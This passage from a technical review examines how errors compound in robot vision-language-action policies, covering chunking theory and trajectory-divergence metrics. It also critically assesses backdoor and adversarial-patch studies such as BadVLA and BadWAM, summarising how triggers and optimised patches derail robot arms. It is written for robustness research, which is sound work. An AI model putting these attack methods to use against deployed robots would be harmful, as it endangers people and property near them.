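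*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) argues that controlling the end effector normally provides this stability. A fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position, so one wrong target matters little once the following targets are right. This argument works for absolute positions, such as "go to 31 cm", but not for the displacement commands of OpenVLA and similar policies. Errors in displacement commands add up instead of fading, so $\rho$ is 1, while the definition requires it to be less than 1. In Goyal's replays of fixed commands, the typical disturbance grew slightly on all twelve simulated tasks, which is consistent with this.

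Contact with objects, which the error recurrence also left out, can break the assumptions of both stability and smooth motion.

The $1.05^H$ result covers only policies that respond smoothly to the present state and add, at most, random noise that does not depend on that state. Many current policies fall outside this class. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions from an earlier observation, and π0 generates actions from noise whose effect can vary with the state. For a wider class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues proved only a weaker result, in which large errors may be confined to rare runs. Neither result predicts how often a VLA will fail on a household task.

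### Corruption enters as an extra input

The theorems concern *learning error*, the difference between the policy and the expert when both observe the state correctly. A blurred camera image adds something else. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\delta_t$ is the action deviation at step $t$, the command is

$$u_t = \pi^*(x_t) + \big[\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big] + \delta_t$$

More demonstrations can shrink the learning error in the brackets, but they don't necessarily shrink $\delta_t$. Even a policy that copies the expert perfectly can choose the wrong action when the image is corrupted. DAgger has the same limitation unless its training runs include the corruption.

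The definition of stability still helps. If the learned policy and the arm together are stable, and no deviation exceeds $d$, then the corrupted run can never be further from its clean reference than

$$\frac{C\,d}{1-\rho}$$

With $C = 1$, this is the level at which the contracting recurrence settles. Simchowitz and colleagues show that stable robot dynamics, a stable expert and accurate imitation on clean demonstrations don't guarantee that the learned policy keeps the arm stable. If it doesn't, a small deviation caused by a blurred image can grow in the same way as one caused by a learning error.

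Ross and Bagnell's bound also accounts for the corruption if we measure $\varepsilon$ on corrupted images of the states that the expert visits. The bound is then informative when the corruption only occasionally changes a discrete choice, such as whether to close the gripper. A steady blur that shifts every movement by a fraction of a millimetre would raise $\varepsilon$ to 1 and make the bound useless again.

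### How action chunks can limit errors

Zhang and colleagues proved that executing a chunk of actions without feedback can prevent errors from growing exponentially, although engineers often warn against this practice. Their theorem requires the robot to be stable in open loop. The policy must also plan each chunk as if it were controlling a simulated robot that its own actions stabilise, though the simulation need not be accurate. If the executed chunk is long enough, the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

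The policy can respond wrongly to an error only when it receives a new observation. Within a chunk, the arm damps both the existing error and the effect of the wrong response. Suppose that the response could enlarge an error tenfold, while the arm removes a fifth of any error at each step. After 11 steps, less than a tenth of the error remains, which more than offsets the tenfold increase. Offsetting a hundredfold increase would take 21 steps. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the possible increase.

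The benefit of action chunks comes from executing several actions before the next observation, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a policy that predicts 16 actions but replans after the first one.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions on 100 demonstrations from a difficult but stable artificial system. Every policy imitated the training data with errors of at most one in a million. When the policies were run, the errors of those with frequent feedback could still grow exponentially, and chunking limited this growth.

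Another experiment used a simulated arm that had to hang up a tool. The policies received the full state as numbers, so poor vision could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but the gain faded for long chunks. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 actions leaves the arm without feedback for 1.6 seconds. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is unstable in open loop, simple chunking severely reduced performance.

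For such unstable systems, the paper recommends changing the demonstrations. The robot executes the expert's commands with random noise added, but the recording keeps the commands the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small errors. When half of the demonstrations were noisy, behaviour cloning performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, without repeated rounds of expert labelling. Like DAgger, this method teaches the policy to recover when the gripper is displaced and the camera shows it correctly, but not when the image is false.

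### How action chunks can add up errors

*SilentDrift* (January 2026), a paper on VLA security, points out that action chunks can also let errors build up. The policy can't use new images to correct errors within a chunk, so an error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps.

This is compatible with the theorem because the two claims concern different errors and make different assumptions about the arm. Zhang and colleagues consider a policy that responds badly to its own earlier errors, on an arm that damps differences without feedback. The 5 cm calculation assumes a new error in the same direction at every step, on an arm that doesn't damp differences. The table separates these two factors for one chunk of 50 actions, using illustrative values.

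| Error | Arm removes a fifth of any difference per step | Arm keeps every difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm at the start of the chunk, nothing added later | Less than 0.001 mm left at the end | 10 mm left at the end |
| None at the start, 1 mm added at every step | 5 mm at the end | 50 mm at the end |

A stable arm limits the steady error to 5 mm. With displacement commands and no damping, the gripper passes the 20 mm limit for the soup tin before the policy receives its next image.

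More frequent images don't always reduce drift. In the earlier example, the policy that replanned at every step but enlarged its error by 5% each time left the gripper about 209 mm off after 50 steps, compared with 50 mm for a fixed chunk. Shorter chunks therefore reduce drift only if the policy still steers in roughly the right direction when its images are corrupted.

Chunking also makes the effects of a brief fault rarer but larger. Suppose one camera image is corrupted, and every action the policy computes from it is off by 1 mm in the same direction. A policy that replans at every step will use this image and move the gripper 1 mm off course. A policy that executes 50 actions per image has a 2% chance of using it, but if it does, the gripper ends up 50 mm off course. The average displacement is 1 mm in both cases.

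## Measuring divergence from the path of the gripper

The displacements in the worked examples came from assumed errors. To measure a real displacement, a researcher needs recordings of the gripper's path from a corrupted run and a clean run of the same task, and a rule for deciding which differences between the paths matter.

### Recording and pairing two runs

A simulator's physics engine supplies the gripper's position and orientation at every step. On a real arm, encoders measure the angle of each joint, and *forward kinematics* calculates the gripper's position from these angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. *CosmoH2G* (2026) uses both methods and records the centre of the gripper's contact area. The choice of point affects the measurement. If the hand tilts by 5 degrees around a wrist 100 mm behind the fingertips, the fingertips move almost 9 mm while the wrist stays in place.

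Gripper poses are less accurate when they are estimated from video. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared such estimates with the simulator's own values and found average errors of 3.28 mm and 1.42 degrees. A position error of that size could hide the first few steps of a drift of 1 mm per step.

The two runs should share the task, the starting state and the *random seed* (the number that determines a program's random choices). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same 50 starting states per task and the same seed for clean and triggered runs in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*.

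Sharing the seed matters most for policies that generate actions from random noise, because if the two runs of a pair start from different noise, some of the distance between them comes from the noise. Using the same noise for every pair would give every pair the same bias, since *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$* found that one noise sample biases the actions in a similar direction on different tasks. Using several seeds, each for both runs of a pair, avoids both problems. Random corruption such as pixel noise needs its own random-number generator. Otherwise it uses up numbers that the policy would have drawn, and the two runs no longer share their noise.

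### Distance, angle and final error

The table shows the gripper's position every five control steps as it moves towards the soup tin in two runs. Positions are in millimetres forward and to the left, and the gripper is always at the same height in both runs. The last column gives the largest distance from the clean reference among several repeated clean runs. All values are illustrative.

| Reading | Clean position | Corrupted position | Distance | Extra tilt | Largest distance in clean reruns |
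|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 mm | 0° | 0 mm |
| 1 | 20, 0 | 20, 2 | 2 mm | 0° | 1 mm |
| 2 | 40, 0 | 40, 3 | 3 mm | 1° | 4 mm |
| 3 | 60, 0 | 60, 5 | 5 mm | 1° | 4 mm |
| 4 | 80, 0 | 80, 8 | 8 mm | 2° | 5 mm |
| 5 | 100, 0 | 100, 13 | 13 mm | 3° | 6 mm |
| 6 | 120, 0 | 120, 21 | 21 mm | 4° | 6 mm |

If $p_t$ is the clean position and $p'_t$ the corrupted position at the same time, the distance between them is

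$$d_t = \|p'_t - p_t\| = \sqrt{(x'_t-x_t)^2+(y'_t-y_t)^2+(z'_t-z_t)^2}$$

In this example only the leftward coordinate differs, so the distance equals the gap to the left.

For orientation, the natural measure is the angle of the single turn that would bring one gripper into line with the other. With the two orientations written as 3-by-3 rotation matrices $R$ and $R'$, it is

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\operatorname{tr}(R^\top R') - 1}{2}$$

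where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. At the last reading this sum is 2.9951, the fraction is 0.9976 and the angle is 4 degrees. Simply subtracting recorded angles can go badly wrong, because 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart. *Quaternions*, which describe a rotation with four numbers, have a similar trap. As *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) notes, reversing the sign of all four numbers leaves the rotation unchanged.

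*Sensorimotor Alignment* also combines position in metres and rotation in radians into one cost, with equal weights by default. With those weights, a tilt of 1.2 degrees counts as much as the 21 mm miss in the table. Plotting position and rotation separately avoids this problem.

The *final error* is the distance when the movement ends. For a grasp, measure-time is the moment the gripper should close, here reading 6, when the error is 21 mm, 1 mm more than the grasp tolerates. The end of the recording is often the wrong moment to use, because the last position in a failed run may show only where the arm wandered after it missed. In the clean LIBERO runs in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), successful attempts took a median of 102 steps, while every failed attempt continued to the limit of 240.

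Some measures describe the shape of one path without comparing it to another point by point. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, calculated the length of the path and its *jerk*, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes:

$$L=\sum_t\|p_{t+1}-p_t\| \qquad\qquad \text{jerk}_t=\frac{\|p_{t+3}-3p_{t+2}+3p_{t+1}-p_t\|}{(\Delta t)^3}$$

Path length and jerk can both miss a drift. The corrupted path in the table is only about 2% longer than the clean one. A drift that adds the same displacement at every step contributes nothing to the jerk, because its terms cancel.

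### Paths that differ only in speed

In a hypothetical third run, the arm pauses for one reading and then follows the clean path exactly. It is 20 mm behind at every later reading, so the distance at matched times makes this run look almost as bad as the one that misses the tin.

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) removes such delays by matching each point on one path to one or more points on the other. The matching must start and end with the paths' own endpoints, and it can't go backwards or skip a point. Let $W(k,m)$ be the smallest total cost of matching the clean path up to its point $k$ with the other path up to its point $m$. It equals the distance between these two points plus the lowest total among the three matches that can come just before:

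$$W(k,m) = \|p_k - p'_m\| + \min\{W(k-1,m-1),\ W(k-1,m),\ W(k,m-1)\}$$

A program fills in this grid from the start, and the last cell gives the total. For the hesitant run, the total is zero once it reaches the tin, because the first clean point can match both of the run's first two readings. For the drifting run, pairing the readings one to one gives the lowest total, which is 0 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 13 + 21, or 52 mm.

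Researchers usually divide this total by a measure of length, but the measure they choose varies. Lin and colleagues divided by the combined number of points on both paths, which here gives 52/14, or 3.7 mm. The average distance at matched times for the same paths is 7.4 mm, twice as much.

The *Fréchet distance* uses the same kind of matching but takes the largest gap instead of the total. *RT-Trajectory* (2023) applied it to gripper paths and compares it to the shortest leash that would connect two walkers, each following one path without turning back. The distance is 21 mm for the drifting run and zero for the hesitant run.

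Ignoring speed completely can also be a problem, for instance when the gripper must close at a particular moment. *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024) therefore used the Fréchet distance to compare the shapes of its paths, and compared their speeds separately. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes another option, which is to limit how far apart in time two matched points may be.

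This limit can change the result considerably. Lin and colleagues compared the paths that pairs of policies took on the same task from the same starting state. When only one of the two policies succeeded, the median distance between their paths was 2.5 to 6.1 times as large as when both did, depending on the limit and the way of averaging.

### When a run has left its reference

Even clean runs don't all follow the same path, so a distance above zero doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. The last column of the table defines a band around the reference path. *Divergence onset* is the first of a chosen number of consecutive readings, say three, at which the corrupted run is outside this band. The run is outside at reading 1, back inside at reading 2, and outside from reading 3 onward, so the onset is at reading 3, or step 15. An observer can't confirm this until reading 5, the third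 consecutive reading outside the band.

A handful of reruns gives a band that is too narrow. If five reruns define it, another clean run has a one in six chance of being the furthest from the reference at any given reading, and so falling outside the band. With twenty reruns, the chance is one in 21. Requiring three readings in a row outside the band helps less than it would if the readings were independent, because a run that is off course at one reading is usually off course at the next. A good check is to treat each clean rerun in turn as if it were corrupted, build the band from the others and count the false onsets.

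The width of the band depends on the policy. Lin and colleagues ran four policies five times from each of several starting states. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which don't sample their actions, repeated their paths exactly. UniVLA and π0.5 do sample, and the median time-warped distance between their repeated paths was 5.3 mm for UniVLA and 6.7 mm for π0.5.

Even without sampling, a policy may not repeat a run exactly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, and 4% of attempts ended differently. It attributes this to low-precision arithmetic on a busy graphics processor. The simulator may also add variation. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), researchers reran a published policy with its official seeds, and on some tasks the scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspected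 small changes in lighting and shadows.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests for such variation by replaying a run up to the point where a change would normally begin, changing nothing, and checking that the rest matches the clean run. Of 478 such runs with ten policies, only one had a different outcome on the instruction under test.

A band built from reruns with the same seed shows whether the corruption changed the path at all. If that band has zero width, the rule needs a minimum distance, such as 1 mm. A band built from reruns with different seeds shows whether the change is larger than the policy's ordinary variation.

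### Gradual or abrupt, linear or exponential

A simple test for abruptness divides the largest increase between two readings by the sum of all increases:

$$s = \frac{\max_t\,(d_t - d_{t-1})}{\sum_t \max(0,\ d_t - d_{t-1})}$$

A value near 1 means that almost all of the divergence happened at once. A plot of the logarithm of the distance shows how the divergence grows. If the distance grows by a factor of $g$ with each reading, then $\ln d_t = \ln d_0 + t\ln g$, and the plot is a straight line. Linear growth produces a curve that flattens. The table compares the drifting run with two others that also end 21 mm off course.

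| Run | Distance at readings 1 to 6 (mm) | Largest increase as a share of the total | Increases in ln *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 3.5, 7, 10.5, 14, 17.5, 21 | 17% | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22, 0.18 |
| Drifting run from the example | 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 | 38% | 0.41, 0.51, 0.47, 0.49, 0.48 |
| Sudden jump | 1, 1, 1, 1, 21, 21 | 95% | 0, 0, 0, 3.04, 0 |

In the example run, the logarithm of the distance rises by nearly the same amount at each reading, so the distance grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 each time. Readings from before the onset of divergence are weak evidence in this test because they may be ordinary variation.

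The share depends on the interval between readings. A factor of 1.6 over five steps is about 1.10 per step, so taking a reading at every step would reduce the largest share from 38% to about 9%. Two experiments can therefore be compared only if they use the same interval, such as half a second.

The log plot is slow to show exponential growth when corruption continues throughout the run. In the earlier recurrence with $a = 1.05$ and 1 mm of new error per step, the distance at first grows almost linearly, because the new errors outweigh the growth of the old ones. The exponential part dominates only well above 20 mm, by which time the grasp has failed. The growth is visible sooner in the increase in distance at each step, which would be constant if growth were linear but here rises from 1 mm to almost 2 mm by step 15.

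Even a straight log plot doesn't identify the cause of the divergence. The policy may be reacting badly to its own displacement, or the corruption may affect the policy more strongly as the camera gets closer to the tin.

### Action deviation along a diverging path

Once two runs have parted, comparing their commands step by step mixes two effects. Let $\pi(x)$ be the policy's action for a clean image of state $x$, and $\pi(c(x))$ its action for a corrupted image of that state. If the clean run is in state $x$ and the corrupted run in state $x'$, the difference between their commands is

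$$\pi(c(x')) - \pi(x) = \big[\pi(c(x')) - \pi(x')\big] + \big[\pi(x') - \pi(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the action deviation, and the second is the policy's response to the gripper's different position. In the contracting example, the brackets cancel once the gripper has settled 10 mm off course, so the policy issues identical commands in both runs while the grippers stay 10 mm apart.

A researcher can isolate the first bracket by querying the policy twice in the same state, once with each image, and executing only one of the outputs. *RefCloth* (2026), which tests tablecloths with adversarial patterns, did this in eight frozen states, replacing the image from one camera or from both. For policies that output chunks of actions, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* scales each number in the action by its typical size, measures the difference at each step and averages over the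 chunk. It compared differently worded instructions for one image, but the same calculation works equally well for two images and one instruction.

Some papers, *BadWAM* among them, plot a running total of action deviations:

$$S_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |\delta_t|$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the curve can never fall. It rises in a straight line if every deviation is 1 mm, and it still rises if the deviations shrink from 1 mm to 0.5 mm to 0.25 mm. If the deviations alternate between 1 mm left and 1 mm right, the total after 50 steps is 50 mm, although the gripper may never have been more than 1 mm off course. A rising total is therefore not evidence of amplification, which has to be shown from the individual deviations and the gripper's actual displacement.

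Total deviation also grows with the length of a run. At the median durations Lin and colleagues recorded, a failed run would accumulate 2.4 times as much deviation as a successful one, even if every step deviated by the same amount.

### Success rates, plots and stages

A success rate doesn't measure the gripper's path. Higham and colleagues tested π0.5 and another VLA, VLANeXt, on LIBERO-Spatial with altered camera angles. π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of attempts and VLANeXt in 68.0%. In π0.5's successful runs, the gripper opened and closed 37.8% more than on unaltered images, and the runs took 22.5% longer. The increases for VLANeXt were 2.5% and 4.2%. With one of the adversarial tablecloths in *RefCloth*, π0.5 still succeeded but needed 348 steps instead of 92.

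Papers on backdoors, such as *BadVLA*, often plot one clean and one corrupted path. Such a plot shows where the arm went but usually omits time and orientation, and it can't show how typical the pair is. Lin and colleagues reduced this last problem with a fixed rule, choosing as their example the case whose distances best matched the medians of the whole data set.

Distance doesn't determine the outcome either. In the same study, 90% of the pairs in which both policies succeeded were between 7.6 and 20.7 mm apart, and 90% of those in which only one succeeded were between 16.7 and 82.0 mm apart, so a distance of 18 mm is consistent with both outcomes.

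Counting completed stages adds some of the missing information. Huang and colleagues divided a task into approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement, each of which requires the one before. Their triggers are physical objects, such as a cup that the attacker wants the tampered policy to fetch instead of the object named in the instruction. With OpenVLA-OFT, two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT, nearly always reached the cup but had final success rates of only 7.6% and 14.8%. GoBA's completion rate fell by 49.8 percentage points between lift and release, while BackdoorVLA-VT's fell by 45 points between release and stable placement.

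However, the stages depend on thresholds that can be much larger than the drift. Huang and colleagues count an approach as complete when the gripper comes within 80 mm of the object. By that standard, the run in the table completes its approach and fails at the grasp, as does a run that stays on course until something knocks the gripper aside at the last moment.

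## Experiments that compare clean and corrupted runs

In November 2024, Wang and colleagues published one of the first tests of adversarial patches on VLAs and wrote that errors in one dimension of the movement "tend to propagate and magnify over time". Later papers make similar claims, and several show an arm that starts normally and fails late. But a gripper can also end up far from its clean path without magnification, if every new image adds an error of the same size.

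### One wrong number in every action

Wang and colleagues tested OpenVLA with a patch that pushed one of the seven numbers in the action to zero at every step. They made 500 attempts on each of the four LIBERO suites. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of attempts. It failed in more than 99% when the patch targeted any one of the three displacements, and in 68% to 98% when it targeted one of the three rotations.

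A constant error along one axis can cause these failures without being magnified. Suppose the gripper normally moves 4 mm towards the soup tin at each step. If the forward command is always zero, the gripper falls another 4 mm behind the clean run at every step and is 120 mm short after 30 steps. The plotted paths fit this explanation, since the arm's range of movement shrank along the attacked axis.

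The action deviations in these experiments were also large. One type of patch changed the three displacements by an average of 11.4% of the largest possible error, or at least 14 of OpenVLA's 256 bins, and 99.5% of runs failed. Another type, designed to turn the gripper away from its intended direction, caused a larger average deviation (14.5%) but fewer failures (89.7%). The deviations come from validation data, not from the runs. This may explain part of the mismatch, because an attacked arm soon reaches states that the data don't contain.

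The failure rates may include some runs that were only slow. The step limit for each suite was the largest number of steps in its training data, so an arm that took a long detour could time out on its way to a good grasp.

### Paths that begin normally

*BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025) describes a more gradual failure. Its attack trains the model in two stages. The first changes the part of the model that processes images, so that images containing the trigger produce very different latent vectors from clean ones. The second freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations. Neither stage specifies a wrong movement. The robot's actions when the trigger is in view are a side effect of the later layers receiving unfamiliar vectors.

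On the four LIBERO suites, the tampered OpenVLA models completed 95.0% to 96.7% of their runs on clean images and almost none with the trigger in view. *BadVLA* reports this as an attack success rate of 96.6% to 100%. These figures equal the tampered model's clean success rate divided by the untampered model's, capped at 100%, as expected if every triggered run failed. The attack success rate was only 1.2% when training left out the part that separates triggered images from clean ones, so the failures depend on the latent shift.

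However, this shift is too large to count as a small perception error. It left clean and triggered representations with a similarity of only 0.21, and every new image that shows the trigger can produce it again.

The evidence about the arm's path comes from plots, some of them for the soup-tin instruction. The main text describes a gradual drift, but the appendix describes detours and irregular motion, which sounds more like incoherent movement. Neither gives a growth rate, so a constant error at every step could also explain the drift.

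*BadWAM* (July 2026) shows a similar run as a series of camera images. The robot has to place several objects in order. In the attacked run, it starts plausibly and reaches the right area, then drifts, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second object. This is a single example, and once the objects have fallen, the robot faces a different scene from the one in the clean run, so the later images can't show how much of the failure came from drift.

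Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured what happens at the very start of the divergence in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. The attack is "partially observable" because the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 steps of a run and designs one patch from them. The patch, which stays in every later image, covers 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of OpenVLA's input image.

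The clean and attacked runs share the same state when the patch appears, so the difference between their next actions measures the patch's direct effect on the action. On LIBERO-Long, the first patched image turned the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in most runs.

If the gripper moves 3 mm per step, a 30 to 60 degree change in direction puts it only 1.6 to 3 mm from the clean path after one step. If the change in direction stayed the same, the gap would reach 20 mm after 7 to 13 steps. The plotted gap would widen gradually, even though the command changed abruptly in a single step. A path that looks normal at the start is therefore weak evidence that the action deviation was small.

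Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report that the attacked arm quickly left its path, moved briefly back towards it and then veered off again. They optimised the patch partly to make the path bend sharply, so we can infer little from these bends about the effects of blur or fog.

### Random noise as a control

An optimised attack may succeed partly because the policy performs poorly on any unusual image. Researchers can check this by adding random corruption of the same strength. The table shows LIBERO success rates from two such comparisons.

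| Policy | Corruption | Clean images | Random version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Taowen Wang and colleagues) | Small patch | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Joint model (*BadWAM*) | Slight change to the whole image | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% |
| IDM model (*BadWAM*) | Slight change to the whole image | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% |

In *BadWAM*, the joint model predicts future images and actions together, while the IDM model predicts the future first and derives the actions from it. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

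For OpenVLA, a random patch did little harm, so the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the failures. For the two models in *BadWAM*, random noise alone caused almost three quarters of the drop in success. Optimising the corruption lowered success by another 9 to 10 percentage points, a difference that is probably real given 40 tasks and 20 trials per task. *BadWAM* calls random noise "much weaker" than the attack, which understates the damage the noise did.

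Although the noise was different for every observation, its effects on the movement did not necessarily cancel out, because different noise patterns may affect the policy in the same way, for instance by making every object look slightly further away. Success rates don't show whether this happened.

*BadWAM* also tried a stronger attack that used the models' internal gradients to design a single corruption at the start of each run. Success rates fell further, to 49.2% and 52.8%. A fixed corruption might push the arm in a more consistent direction than one that changes with every plan, and consistent errors add up faster. But the stronger attack also used much more information about the model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of consistency.

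### Larger totals in failed runs

When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range, the largest drop in success rate in *BadWAM*, from 96.5% to 43.1%, was for a third model, which outputs only actions. Damage varied greatly between tasks, and under attack this model succeeded at most 25% of the time on 17 of the 40 LIBERO tasks. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the same attack lowered the three models' success rates by only 7 to 18 percentage points.

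To explain the failures, *BadWAM* compared the model's actions for clean and corrupted images of the same state each time the robot made a new plan. The actions differed throughout the runs, and the cumulative difference was larger in failed runs, which the paper interprets as a sign of progressive drift.

However, such a total can only rise, so failed runs may have higher totals just because they last longer. Comparing runs after the same number of plans removes the difference in length, but late in the comparison only the slow successful runs are left, because the faster ones have finished.

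The attack was also designed to make the deviations persist. Before each plan, the attacker queried the model with 16 corrupted versions of the current image to find a change that strongly shifted the actions. The attack thus added a new error at every plan, whether or not earlier errors had grown.

We would expect a larger total in failed runs even if the policy corrected its errors well. Suppose nine tenths of the position error carries over to the next step. A run with 1 mm of new error per step settles 10 mm off course and still grasps the soup tin, while a run with 2.5 mm per step settles 25 mm off course and misses. The failed run has the larger total, even though errors don't compound in either run.

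Some failures may not involve drift. The attack mainly changed the displacement and gripper commands, and a gripper that closes too early can ruin a grasp even when the arm follows a good path. Separate totals for the two types of command in failed and successful runs would show how many failures began with the gripper.

### Runs in which the policy recovers

*RobustVLA* (2025) argues that a policy can't recover once a single action deviates, because its training data seldom contain recoveries. According to the paper, this leads to misaligned grasps, a jittery gripper or cumulative drift. The lack of recovery data is a plausible cause of these failures, but the other experiments show that policies often cope with deviations.

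The clearest example is the weakest attack in *BadWAM*, which changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range while also trying to leave the model's predicted future unchanged. The joint and IDM models still completed 97.3% and 96.9% of their runs, close to their clean results. The attack corrupted the image before every plan throughout the run, so the resulting errors must have been negligible, faded or stayed within what the tasks tolerate. Raising the limit to 3% of the range reduced success to 63.0% and 67.0%, and raising it to 10% reduced success to zero.

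Patches can also delay a run without making it fail. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues used a score that counts a failed run as 1 and a delayed success as the share of its spare steps it used. With patches designed from the first 30 steps, failure rates ranged from 72.8% to 90.7% across the four suites, and scores from 79.6% to 96.0%. These figures imply that successful runs used, on average, 25% to 57% of their spare steps, depending on the suite. On LIBERO-Spatial, a run that normally takes 100 steps would take about 160. The arm must have strayed or hesitated in many of these runs, yet it finished the task with the patch still in view.

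Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also tested an older patch for comparison. In their example runs, it caused only brief deviations, and they report that the robot typically recovered. But between 53% and 60% of runs with this patch failed at the same setting. That figure includes runs that would have failed on clean images, but the few plotted paths still may not represent the rest.

Failure rates did not rise consistently with task length, even though longer tasks give errors more time to build up. They were 73.8% on LIBERO-Spatial (with a limit of 220 steps), 90.7% on Object (280), 72.8% on Goal (300) and 86.6% on Long (520). Xiaofei Wang and colleagues suggest that the short movements in Spatial let the policy correct small deviations before the end, while deviations accumulate on Long. But the suites also differ in their objects, layouts and clean failure rates, so these results neither confirm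 nor rule out an effect of length.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a recent benchmark for faults in a robot's physical set-up, suggests that the type of command also matters. One test corrupted the position that the arm reported to OpenVLA-OFT, and success on LIBERO-Spatial stayed at 97.0%, apparently because the policy located the arm from the camera images instead. Another test added the same noise to the arm controller's position estimate, which made the arm move wrongly. With 2 cm of noise, success fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. The camera images were correct, but the policy failed to compensate for the motion errors in about half of the runs.

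OpenVLA-OFT outputs displacements, while another policy, X-VLA, outputs the absolute position and orientation that the gripper should reach. Calibration faults barely affected X-VLA, which completed 96.8% of its runs with them and 97.6% without. *LIBERO-RIG* suggests that an absolute target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in displacement commands can accumulate. The result supports that explanation, but the two policies differ in more than their commands. A stronger test would train two versions of one policy, one for each type of command, and give both the same faults. It would also need corrupted images, because a policy that misreads the tin's position will send the wrong absolute target.

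### Tests on physical robots

The path plots in *BadVLA* and all results in *BadWAM* come from simulation. *BadWAM* avoided physical robots for safety, because its attack searches for movements that make the task fail and might cause collisions. Speed would also have been an obstacle, because a real arm would have to stop and wait during the unoptimised search, which took 2.6 to 31 seconds per plan, depending on the number of trial images.

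Patches also work on physical arms. Taowen Wang and colleagues tested their attack on a UR10e industrial arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. It succeeded in more than 43% of them, compared with up to 100% in simulation. They describe the arm's movements as erratic, which doesn't suggest gradual drift.

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues printed a patch 18 cm wide and mounted it in the workspace of another arm controlled by OpenVLA. With 50 trials per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% on a task with a bottle and a pot, and from 58% to 8% on a task with a toy tiger and two bowls. These results show that a printed pattern can disrupt a real robot through its camera. For the physical arms, both patch studies present success rates and camera stills, which can't show whether the distance from a clean path grew at a steady or increasing rate.

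*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested faults that can occur without an attacker, in 200 attempts with physical robots. One fault removed the view from an external camera, another replaced it with old images, and a third made the two camera views contradict each other. In a further test, a distracting object stood where the target usually was. The two policies, π0.5 and LaWAM, did well under normal conditions and much worse under most of these changes, in line with the simulated results.

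In one physical attempt, LaWAM made a pushing movement without touching the object. The gripper's path in such a run may stay close to the clean reference. A policy can therefore fail by repeating a familiar path when the scene requires a different one, and measuring trajectory divergence would not reveal that failure.

### How to test for amplification

Higham and colleagues note that researchers have often studied either the robot's path or its robustness to changed inputs, and have measured robustness mainly by success rate. Studying amplification requires measuring both, because it occurs when the policy's reaction to being off course pushes the gripper further off course.

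For a policy that outputs displacements, and an arm that executes them exactly, the final gap between two runs is the sum of all the differences between their commands. Each difference consists of the action deviation and the policy's response to its changed position. With the same symbols as before, where $x_t$ is the clean run's state, $x'_t$ the corrupted run's state and $c$ the corruption, the gap is

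$$p'_T - p_T = \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\pi(c(x'_t))-\pi(x'_t)\big]}_{\text{added by the corruption}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\pi(x'_t)-\pi(x_t)\big]}_{\text{policy's response}}$$

The policy is correcting the error if its response points back towards the clean path, and amplifying it if the response points further away. The table applies this to the earlier recurrence, with 1 mm of new error per step for 50 steps.

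| Share of the error that survives each step | Added by the corruption | Policy's response | Final displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 mm | −40 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 50 mm | 0 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.05 | 50 mm | +159 mm | 209 mm |

A running total of action deviations would be 50 mm in all three cases. Only the policy's response distinguishes them.

*BadWAM*'s attack already produces much of the data this test needs. Before each plan in an attacked run, it computes the model's actions for the clean image as well as for the corrupted ones. A matched clean run supplies the remaining commands. The two sums would then be easy to calculate for hundreds of runs, provided they include only the part of each plan that the robot executes. The test is harder with a printed patch because the camera never records the clean image. The researcher would have to stop the arm, remove the patch and take another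 picture.

The corruption may also have a stronger effect once the arm is off course. That would be a form of compounding, but it would appear in the part added by the corruption. A researcher can test for this by applying the same corruption to images from the clean run and checking whether the actions deviate less there.

Delays can distort this comparison, so it should match states by progress through the task rather than by step number. It should also stop before the gripper touches anything, because the sum no longer holds when an object blocks the arm. Repeating the comparison with random noise of the same strength would show whether any amplification is specific to the attack.

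A more direct approach is to stop the corruption partway through a run and observe what the policy does next. *Beyond Patch Removal* does this by restoring saved states.

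## Experiments that remove the corruption partway

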